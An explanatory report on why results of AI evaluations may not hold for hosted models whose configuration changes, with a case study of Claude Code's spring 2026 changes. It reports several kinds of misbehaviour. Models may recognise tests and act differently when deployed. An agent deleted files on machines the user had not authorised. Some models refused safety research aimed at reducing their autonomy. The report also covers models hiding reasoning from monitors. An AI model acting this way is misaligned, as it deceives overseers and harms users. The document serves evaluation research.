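# Whether AI systems behave in use as they did when evaluated: changing configurations and what audits can verify

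## What an evaluation says about the system in use

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers give the system a set of tasks or requests, score its answers and publish a figure, such as the share of harmful requests it refused. Customers and regulators then treat that figure as information about a product. Most people use a hosted model, meaning they reach it over the internet while it runs on the provider's computers. The provider can change almost anything about how the model runs without changing its name, so the system people use in June may differ from the one researchers tested in March.

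### How a hosted model answers a request

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. The weights do nothing until other software feeds them text. When a person types a question into a chat application, the application sends the question and a model name to the provider, whose software picks a server to handle the request.

The model receives much more than the user's question. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a single turn includes general instructions, a list of tools the agent may call, and an input that combines the user's message with files and details of the user's machine (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the next step, inference, as sending the model this prompt and having it generate a response. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word),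 the software draws one, and the process repeats. Many models produce reasoning before the answer. If the output contains a call to a tool, such as a web search, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and starts inference again. Filters may check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

Everything on the provider's or developer's side that shapes the answer makes up the configuration. The model together with the configuration that answers a given request is the served system. Each part of a configuration has changed, or has differed between two setups, in some documented case:

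- The weights themselves. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model kept the label GPT-4o throughout, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the provider or developer adds to every conversation. An unauthorized change to it led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025, according to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*.
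- Reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model thinks before and while it answers. Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with reasoning off for Claude 4, on for Opus 4.6 and at maximum effort for Opus 4.7, as the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recounts.
- Tools. In the same series of tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a planning tool, which Anthropic took away for Claude 4.
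- The harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, manages its context and runs its actions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the interaction grew.
- Filters. In June 2026 Anthropic announced, in the document that accompanied its model Claude Fable, that it would silently degrade answers whenever a classifier detected someone using the model for frontier AI development. After protests it switched such requests to another model instead, and did so visibly, as Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* records.
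- Routing, the choice of which model or server answers. *The name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes 100 harmful requests sent to one Gemini model name by two routes. A panel of eleven grader models judged the answers harmful for 57% of the requests on one route and 12% on the other. The experiment could not establish what differed behind the two routes.
- Serving software. Three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). InfoQ (2025) places them in the infrastructure, the routing logic and the process that compiles code for the chips.

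OpenAI's playbook recommends that an evaluation report state the model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards. The list does not include routing or serving software, which an outside tester usually cannot observe.

### Why answers in use can differ from answers under test

A changed configuration is one of four reasons a product may behave differently from the system that was evaluated. The other three would apply even if the provider changed nothing.

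Users may make requests that differ from those in the test. A test made of short English requests, for example, can miss what happens in a long conversation in another language. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists two relevant conditions. The test inputs must represent the inputs that arrive in deployment, and good behaviour must extend beyond the prompts in the test, so that a pass reflects more than having learned to pass the test.

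Results also vary by chance, because the software draws tokens at random. In the LessWrong experiment, 36 of 100 decisions to comply or refuse changed when the same route received the same requests three days later. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises benchmarks that take one or three answers per prompt, which are too few to show how often a prompt will fail when thousands of people send it. A test with too few prompts can also miss rare failures. If a system answers harmfully with probability *p*, the probability that it gives no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, that probability is just under 5% for 299 prompts, which is Kaur's figure. At a harm rate of 0.1%, even a test of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers about 59% of the time.

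The remaining possibility is that the model recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may appear benign during evaluation and behave differently once deployed. OpenAI's playbook describes a test whose result is hard to interpret for this reason. Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 52% of the samples, against 0% in a comparison condition.

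All four can lead to a harmful answer that the evaluation gave no reason to expect, but they call for different remedies. Testing more prompts helps against chance but not against a changed filter. Configuration changes can also, in principle, be traced through records, because someone at the provider made them on a particular day. They can invalidate the results of a sound test even when users' requests stay the same. Only configuration determines whether the deployed system matches the one evaluated.

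### When a result stays attached to a name

Security auditors of ordinary software solve this problem by identifying a program by its hash, a short string computed from the contents of the file. Anyone who later holds a file with the same hash has the program the auditor examined. The public can identify a hosted model only by its name. Ristea and Mavroudis give three definitions that make this difference precise.

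Take a set of names *I* and a set of possible configurations *S*. A resolution is a mapping *r* from names to configurations:

*r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

*r*(*i*) is the configuration that the name *i* leads to, and ⊥ stands for a name that leads nowhere. Since one name can lead to different configurations on different occasions, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration it leads to on occasion *c*. A context *C* is a collection of occasions, defined by a time window, a country, a group of users, or some combination of these.

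The resolution is stable for the name *i* over the context *C*, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*.

A claim about the system named *i*, meant for use in the context *C*, is bound if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥, and unbound otherwise. This means that a claim is bound when the system's name still refers, for later users, to the configuration that the evaluators tested.

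Suppose that evaluators test a model on 1 March and the provider lowers its default reasoning effort on 1 May. Because the resolution is stable through April but not through June, the same claim is bound for someone who relies on it in April and unbound for someone who wants it to cover June as well. Whether a claim is bound always depends on the period it is meant to cover.

A good deal hangs on how finely one distinguishes configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when the name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. A provider that moves a model to another batch of identical servers has changed something, but probably nothing that a refusal test would pick up. If every such change counted, hardly any hosted name would be stable. If only the changes that matter count, somebody has to know which ones matter, and often only a new test can settle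 that. (On their own measurements, OpenAI's model names fall short of the standard, dated versions included.)

An unbound claim can still be true. Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system has some property into two assertions: that a certain configuration had the property when evaluators tested it, and that people who use the system's name now reach that configuration. When a claim comes unbound, only the second assertion fails. For example, if researchers tested GPT-4o a few days before the April 2025 update, their findings remained true of the earlier version. A finding about its arithmetic may well have held for the updated version too, while a finding about how readily it flattered users probably did not, but the researchers could not tell from the name which findings still held. A bound claim can also be false if the test was bad.

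### Whether invisible changes make evaluations meaningless

There is a sweeping argument against relying on evaluations of hosted models at all. It is at its most plausible for reasoning effort, which a provider can adjust without retraining anything. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An evaluation measures behaviour at a particular reasoning setting.
2. The behaviour in question differs from one setting to another.
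3. The provider can change the setting while the product keeps its name.
4. People outside the company cannot see when this happens.
5. So nobody outside can tell whether a given answer came from the setting that the evaluators tested.
6. So the evaluation is meaningless as information about the product.

A test measures a system under particular settings. When scores are still rising with larger token budgets, OpenAI advises evaluators to present a score as performance under the harness and budget used, not as an upper limit on what the system can do. The provider can also change these settings without changing the system's name.

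How much behaviour differs between settings depends on the behaviour, and has to be measured. Reasoning effort has large measured effects on some tasks. Other results change less when parts of a configuration vary. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a trial in which the open model gpt-oss answered a set of science questions under different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test was too small to show whether that spread was more than chance. In the LessWrong experiment, too, almost all of the gap between the two routes came from moderately dangerous requests, such as those involving fraud and hacking. Of the 14 most dangerous requests, one route complied with two and the other with one. That is a small sample, but someone who had tested only one route would not have been badly wrong about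 the other on requests of that kind.

Outsiders can detect some changes to an AI system in use, but not all. A large change that reaches every user is easier to detect because anyone can repeat a test. Forethought points out that a provider could also apply a hidden intervention to a tiny fraction of users and withdraw it quickly, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

Even with all the premises granted, though, the last step does not follow. An invented example shows both what is right in the argument and where it breaks. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests at low reasoning effort and to 12% at high effort. (The numbers are made up, and nothing here implies that more reasoning makes real models more harmful.) Evaluators test the model at low effort and report 2%. In use, the traffic divides evenly between the two settings, so the overall rate is

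0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%,

three and a half times the published figure. The evaluators made no mistake, and the provider need not have deceived anyone; the product may simply have two modes. If the share of high-effort traffic later grows to 80%, the rate in use rises to 10%, although neither setting has changed and a repeat of the original test would again give 2%.

Someone who knows the 2% result and the even split, but nothing about high effort, can still conclude that the overall rate is between 1% and 51%. The low-effort half of the traffic contributes one percentage point. The high-effort half contributes anything from zero, if high effort never produces harm, to 50 points, if it always does. This is a poor estimate, but knowing that high effort produces harm at most ten times as often as low effort, for example, would lower the upper limit to 11%.

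If the split is also unknown, no firm limit remains. Only then is the strong form of the argument correct, in the strict sense that nothing about the product can be deduced from the result. Few people are in this situation. Two settings of one model share their weights and training, so a result at one is some guide to the other, but nobody can say how good a guide without testing both.

Kaur argues against a similar leap in a related debate, where critics have concluded from real defects in safety benchmarks that the benchmarks are nearly worthless. She replies that evidence is a matter of degree, and that one can calculate how much a given result should change our beliefs. This shows how a result can be inconclusive and still be informative. But her calculation concerns sample size and assumes the tested system stays fixed, so it does not measure how much a hidden change to the system would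 weaken the evidence.

The weak form of the argument, that a result covers only the configuration and dates tested unless something links it to later ones, is much easier to defend. Joshi's *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) illustrates both parts of this claim with a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece. The model must state how probable it is that each of several pieces holds that status. An earlier study had found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this badly. Joshi reran the original configuration on new games in a later period and found the same weakness. The model's error, measured by the squared gap between its stated probabilities and the truth, exceeded that of uniform guessing by 0.053. He then rebuilt the configuration and compared the old and new versions on a single day under the same model name. The excess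 error was 0.043 lower with the rebuilt version.

The old result still held at the later date, which would be very unlikely if evaluations of hosted models were uninformative. But the effect was much smaller once six components around the model had changed. Because they changed together, Joshi cannot say which one was responsible. All six were on the researcher's side, not the provider's. He concludes that a claim about behaviour is under-specified if it identifies the system only by name.

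A result can be linked to a later configuration by proving that the configuration is the same or by testing again. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for approving AI systems that includes a third way, which takes less work. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so a change invalidates only the evidence that relied on the changed part. One of the paper's examples is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. If a check on the company's server rejects every refund above a limit, whatever the model outputs, a test of that check remains valid after a change in reasoning effort, but a test of the agent's judgement about who deserves a refund does not. Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method in practice. It also works only as well as the list of dependencies, which for a language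 model is often guesswork.

### Testing the model and testing the deployment

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, reach a related conclusion without supposing that anything changes in secret. Their subject is alignment, roughly the degree to which a system does what its users and designers intend. They write deployed behaviour as a function of three things,

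*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface and tools) and *C* the context of use, including who the users are and who oversees the system. Someone who has studied *M* alone cannot work out *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference. *S* belongs to what a provider or developer configures. *C* takes in the users and their requests, so the argument covers differences in input as well as differences in configuration.

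Their example compares two hospitals that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. The other wraps the model in software that makes it ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two deployments behave differently even though their weights are identical, so no test of the weights could tell them apart.

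On this basis, they distinguish four levels of evidence: properties of the trained model, of single responses to fixed inputs, of a longer interaction, and of a whole deployment with its rules and oversight. They argue that a claim should apply only to the level its evidence comes from. They examined 16 benchmarks and found that most of the evidence was about single responses. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

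The logical point is sound, and the group's own experiment suggests that it matters in practice, because the effect of a scaffold varied too much between models to be measured once and corrected for in every model's score. The group ran three models under four scaffolds. Trained coders, who did not know which scaffold was in use, rated 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well the answers supported checking. A scaffold written to encourage such support raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every scaffold. A correction factor learned on either model would have been useless for the other, so each combination of model and scaffold needs testing. The samples are small, about 15 transcripts per combination, and the ratings measure help with checking, not harm.

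Vishwarupe and colleagues consider evidence from tests of models useful for what it measures. They also address the objection that providers already monitor their deployed systems through usage data and live experiments. They answer that such data record clicks, speed and completed tasks, which show whether a product meets the company's goals but not whether its users can verify what it tells them.

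The harder practical objection is that if every deployment needs its own test, results from different laboratories are no longer comparable, and there are soon more combinations of weights, scaffolding and context than anyone can afford to test. One proposal is to test models under a small set of fixed scaffolds and report all three each time. This makes models comparable again, but a customer whose scaffold is not in the set still has to judge how similar the nearest one is.

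## How reasoning effort and test setup change results

The argument that hidden changes make evaluations meaningless holds only if reasoning settings change what a model does. They usually do on hard technical tasks, but the evidence on safety is more mixed. Thinking makes some models refuse more requests and others fewer. In one simulation of city traffic, it made most models less safe, largely because they took longer to react.

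### How effort works

Providers train models to reason by rewarding good results, which teaches the models to try different strategies and catch their own mistakes, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes. The effort setting, usually a word such as "low", "medium" or "max" sent with the request, controls how much of this reasoning the model does. For example, a model asked to repair a program might read one file and propose a change at low effort, while at high effort it might read ten files, make the change, run the tests and start again when one fails.

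Part of the benefit comes from having more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the model can recognise a success, its chance of succeeding within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 20%, ten attempts give an 89% chance. Real gains are smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time, and because many tasks have no sure way to recognise a right answer. Some products also run several agents in parallel and combine their work. OpenAI tests for hacking ability with a harness of this kind, which keeps many lines of investigation going for days.

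The same arithmetic applies to unsafe actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something its user did not authorise. The chance of at least one such action is about 5% over 50 steps and 39% over 500, even though the risk at each step is the same.

A reasoning effort setting such as "medium" does not fix how much a model reasons. OpenAI notes that the length of a model's reasoning may change during training even when the requested effort stays the same, so two checkpoints set to "medium" may reason for different lengths.

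### What the GPT-5.6 tests show about effort

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. For many capability tests, OpenAI plots results across effort levels instead of publishing one score. In ExploitGym, for example, the models receive 869 known software flaws and must turn each into a working attack. OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model writes, with separate results for two-hour and six-hour time limits.

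One of the curves shows how often a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words while thinking. OpenAI wants low scores because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot hide it from a monitor either. But longer reasoning is harder to control, so a single score could make a model look safer than its predecessor merely because it thinks for longer. When the models reasoned for about 5,000 tokens each, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.7% for GPT-5.4.

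Conclusions about risk still tend to rest on one score per test. Sol scored 55.5% on a set of virology questions, well above OpenAI's warning threshold of 31%, and 43.5% on a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. When such a score is quoted without its chart, readers can't tell what reasoning effort produced it. That matters more for the protocol questions, because a score below a threshold is reassuring only about the settings used in the test.

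More reasoning effort does not always improve results. One test gives an AI model five hours and a single processor to improve a small language model by further training it. OpenAI found that at higher effort settings, its models sometimes tuned their work too narrowly to the evaluation and did worse as a result.

OpenAI is less consistent about settings in its safety tests. In the comparison between types of task, it ran Sol at medium effort to measure how well a monitor could read the model's intentions from its reasoning. It ran most of its tests for reasoning about graders at a single effort level, and matched the levels when comparing Sol with GPT-5.5. The card's text gives no reasoning setting for the tests of disallowed content and of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), although OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators recommends stating one. OpenAI also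 ran both of these without the full set of filters that protects the live product. The results therefore describe the model's own behaviour at an unstated effort level, which differs from what users encounter.

### One model in two setups

A harness can change a score as much as reasoning effort does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, similar to simple video games, whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

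The Standard harness treats all providers alike, and the foundation uses its scores to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed for context management, which means choosing which earlier moves and observations to keep, shorten or drop as the record of a long game grows. The 37-point gap reflects the difference between the harnesses, not progress over time. The lower score, from the Standard harness, is better for comparing Astra with its competitors, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software built to suit it.

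Small choices in how a simulation is set up can matter just as much for safety. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as they steered a delivery agent along 36 routes through a simulated city, choosing moves, turns and waits from camera images. Many such tests pause the simulation while the model thinks. *RT-SAFE* ran every route with and without this pause, in the densest traffic and at each model's default effort. The agents arrived on 91% of trips with the pause and 94% without it, but average collisions per trip rose from 3.3 to 40.7 when the simulation kept running.

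The ranking changed as well: Grok 4.6 had the third-fewest collisions in the frozen city and the most in the moving one. The instructions also differed between the two modes, so the clock may not explain everything. But it must explain most of it, because 34.3 of the 40.7 collisions happened while the model was still deciding, when a frozen city cannot produce any. (The simulator can count one long contact several times, so the comparisons mean more than the totals.)

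In tests of a model's honesty or loyalty, a clumsy harness instead helps the model recognize that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. It started from Petri, an open tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the output of the tested model's tools, often implausibly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute studied the requests sent by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and built a closer imitation of its tools and instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions, it picked the original Petri as the more test-like 74% of the time.

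Scoring rules can also change a result without any change in the system. HealthBench grades medical answers against lists of desirable points, which favours long answers. Without a correction for length, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score drops 13.3 points to 50.9, while GPT-5, whose answers were shorter, drops only to 57.7.

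### Refusals with and without thinking

Thinking seems likely to improve refusals because it gives a model room to identify a request as dangerous, or an alarming one as harmless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four mid-sized models with public weights, using 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones.

Researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse a request, using the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then cut the thinking off after its first fifth and had the model answer eight times from that point. These answers mostly agreed with one another, so later reasoning rarely changed the outcome.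 Making the models think past their natural stopping point did not alter this.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that reasoning settings do affect refusals. It collected 32 answers to each request with thinking off and 32 with it on, then compared the majority response in each setting. The majority changed for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking made three of the four models more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, more inclined to refuse both. No model gave both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals with thinking on.

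These results are compatible. An outcome that is predictable at the first thinking token can still differ from what the same model would have done without thinking, perhaps because turning thinking on already shifts its inclination. A refusal rate measured in one mode can therefore be too low or too high for the other, and evaluators have to determine the direction for each model. The study does not show how far this holds for the largest commercial models, or for smaller changes between low and high effort.

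The British institute did test commercial models, though on an unusual kind of refusal. It asked them to help with safety research, and they sometimes declined work as inappropriate, such as research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. Souly and colleagues report that reasoning made almost no difference to how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, and that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often with reasoning. They found no confirmed sabotage in any of the four models they tested.

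Reasoning had a clearer effect on how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the Opus preview in 12.7% and 17.1%. Some of the increase may be only because a model that writes more has more room to mention its suspicions. Still, two runs with the same refusal rate may not be equally good evidence about real use if the model mentioned a possible test more often in one of them.

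### Actions at higher effort

Signs that effort matters are stronger for agents, which act as well as answer. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with Sol and with GPT-5.5, and graded what each did. Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case from internal use, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, chose three others without asking, and deleted working files there.

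OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which OpenAI's own staff use widely. It saw stronger effects when the system prompt urged the model to keep going, but says such actions remain rare. OpenAI is explaining a difference between two models here, not reporting a measurement of one model at two settings.

Xu and colleagues measured this by running each of their eight models at three effort levels on the same 36 routes, in the moving city with the densest traffic. The table gives the average number of collisions per trip, with the number that happened during a movement, rather than while the model was thinking, in brackets.

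| Model | Lower effort | Middle effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 (3.3) | 29.8 (8.0) | 51.8 (17.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 (7.5) | 28.2 (3.6) | 31.5 (2.5) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 (6.0) | 18.9 (5.4) | 64.9 (4.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 (24.3) | 20.9 (8.9) | 46.6 (1.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 (2.7) | 33.0 (5.5) | 81.2 (8.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 55.2 (4.5) | 71.0 (7.6) | 80.5 (5.6) |
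| Inkling | 29.8 (12.4) | 36.6 (2.4) | 49.4 (5.3) |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 (9.7) | 78.4 (5.8) | 90.1 (2.2) |

For five models, the total rises with each increase in reasoning effort. For Sol, Fable and Sonnet, it falls and then rises again. Most of the increase at the highest effort comes from delay. Fable took 5.8 seconds per decision at its middle setting and 51.9 at its highest, and pedestrians kept walking into it while it was deciding. This would not happen to a chatbot, because its surroundings don't change while it reasons.

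The bracketed figures come closer to measuring the quality of the models' decisions, although they are still affected by delay, because a slow model acts on an out-of-date view of the street. More effort made four models steadily safer while moving and two others, Astra and Gemini, steadily less safe. Results for the remaining two went up and down. Some of this variation is noise. When Xu's group repeated eight routes with different random traffic, Sol's average hardly changed, but DeepSeek's varied by about a third.

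Default effort settings are not comparable across models either. In the software the group used, the default was low for Sol, medium for Astra and high for the two Claude models. A provider can also change a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

### Testing the strongest setting, or all of them

If behaviour depends on reasoning effort, evaluators could test at the most capable setting, or at every setting a provider offers, so that they needn't know which one a given user has. This works well for dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants to attack a computer network will pick whichever setting works best, so the highest score is the one that matters. OpenAI reasons this way about "Critical", the top level of its scale for hacking ability. It gave Sol unusually large amounts of computing time against widely used, well-defended software and found that the model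 did not produce a complete working attack. It applied the conclusion to Terra and Luna too, because they did worse on related tests.

An evaluator can treat a test result as a ceiling on what a model can do only under two conditions. First, it must be the best result across effort settings, because the highest setting doesn't always give the best score. The training test shows this, as does Inkling, which completed 94% of its routes at middle effort and 83% at the highest. Second, the harness must be about as good as anything an attacker could build. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound on what the models could do, since better prompts or software might bring out more. Astra's 62.7% was far below its actual ceiling.

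A tendency is different, because users get whatever mix of settings the product gives them rather than seeking out the one where the model behaves worst. The overall harm rate is an average weighted by use, as in the earlier example of a product with two modes. A test at the most capable setting measures only one of the rates in that average, and not necessarily the largest. At its highest effort, Sonnet 5 had 1.8 collisions per trip while moving, compared with 24.3 at low effort.

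Harm does not always rise or fall steadily with effort, so tests at only the lowest and highest settings may not show the range of results in between. Fable had 25.3 collisions per trip at low effort, 18.9 at the middle setting, which is its default, and 64.9 at the highest. Tests at only the two ends would have overestimated its collisions at the default. DeepSeek's collisions while moving peaked at the middle setting, so the same tests would have missed its worst result, though its counts vary so much that the peak may be chance.

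Testing every setting does restore a limit, because an average cannot exceed its largest component, but it requires many more tests. As calculated earlier, 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1%. To have 95% confidence that this is true of all five settings at once takes 459 clean prompts per setting, or 2,295 in total. With three models and two harnesses there are 30 combinations, and the total passes 19,000. Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about ten times more. The limit also covers only the tested settings, so it does not apply to a product that automatically adjusts its effort to untested values, and it lapses if the provider changes what "medium" means.

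OpenAI has a less resource-intensive method, which estimates the average violation rate rather than setting an upper bound on it. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and counted the violations. The test used a mix of reasoning efforts representative of real use. OpenAI predicted, for instance, that about 8.6 per 100,000 Sol turns would break its rules on harassment. To check the method, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the estimated violation rates with the actual ones. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour.

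When a tendency varies unevenly with reasoning effort, an estimate from real conversations is better than a test at any single setting because it weights each setting by how often it is used. But the estimate goes out of date as soon as the mix of requests changes, and outside evaluators cannot repeat it without the provider's help because they don't have the conversations or know what share of requests runs at each setting.

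## The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model read files, edit them and run commands on a user's computer. Within six weeks it also changed the program's harness and system prompt. Programmers complained for weeks that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes, all in the software around the model.

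| Change | Part of the configuration | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | Reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (longer for some subscribers) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded in resumed sessions | Harness | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of replies | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

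### The lower default effort

Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users found that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. The only change was to the effort value that Claude Code sends with each request. Users could return to high effort with a command.

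Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog inside the product, and in its *Changelog* entry for 4 March it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". The company later added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, and some never noticed the change. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended it on the forum Hacker News, under the name bcherny, one programmer replied that he had learned of it only after the output got much worse and he had lost about a day's work.

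Anthropic took longer to restore the high effort default than its April account suggests. On 7 April it raised the default for Team and Enterprise plans and for people who connect Claude Code through an API key or a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers kept the medium default until the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). Anthropic's release notes list the change for these subscribers under version 2.1.117, although the company wrote in its April account that version 2.1.116 had resolved everything.

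### The bug that discarded reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation with every request, including the reasoning behind earlier edits and commands. To avoid processing it all again each time, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, which they delete after a period of inactivity. If a user returns to a long session after that, the servers must process the conversation again, so the user waits longer and uses more of their allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user leaves a session of 900,000 tokens for an hour and the next message uses a significant share of their allowance.

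On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to make returning to an idle session cheaper. After an hour of inactivity, Claude Code was supposed to leave old reasoning out of only the next request. Because of a bug, it did this for every later request in the session and kept only the latest block of reasoning. For example, Claude might have decided, for a good reason, to leave a certain file alone. A few requests later, the conversation would still show which files it had edited but not why it had avoided that one, so it might edit it after all. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current task. Users saw repetition and odd tool choices. The shortened requests also failed to match the cache, which Anthropic believes is why usage allowances ran out faster than people expected.

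Anthropic neither intended nor announced this behaviour. It fixed the bug on 10 April but did not include it in its long list of fixes for that day.

Anthropic describes the idle session as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones.

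### The limit on length

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it also instructed the model, in Claude Code's system prompt, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

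While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The account does not name this evaluation, give its margin of error or say whether the 3% means percentage points. Reliably detecting a three-point drop can take thousands of runs. One bad result among many evaluations may also be due to chance, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop.

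Anthropic made this change on purpose, but the changelog for 16 April lists dozens of items and doesn't mention the instruction. InfoQ quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. It also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions on brevity remained in the prompt after the withdrawal. The phrases this user quotes differ from the withdrawn instruction, so they may come from other parts of the prompt. The user's evidence is that a script counteracted the behaviour and improved the output, which does not show what the prompt contained.

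### Why testing and staff use did not catch the problems

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from ordinary variation in user feedback. The changes reached different users at different times, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

The evaluations did show a loss from the change to effort. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind that loss, and a more sensitive test would not have corrected the misjudgment.

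The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, whereas an evaluation usually starts each task in a new session. Many employees also used a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal-only experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version looked normal. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

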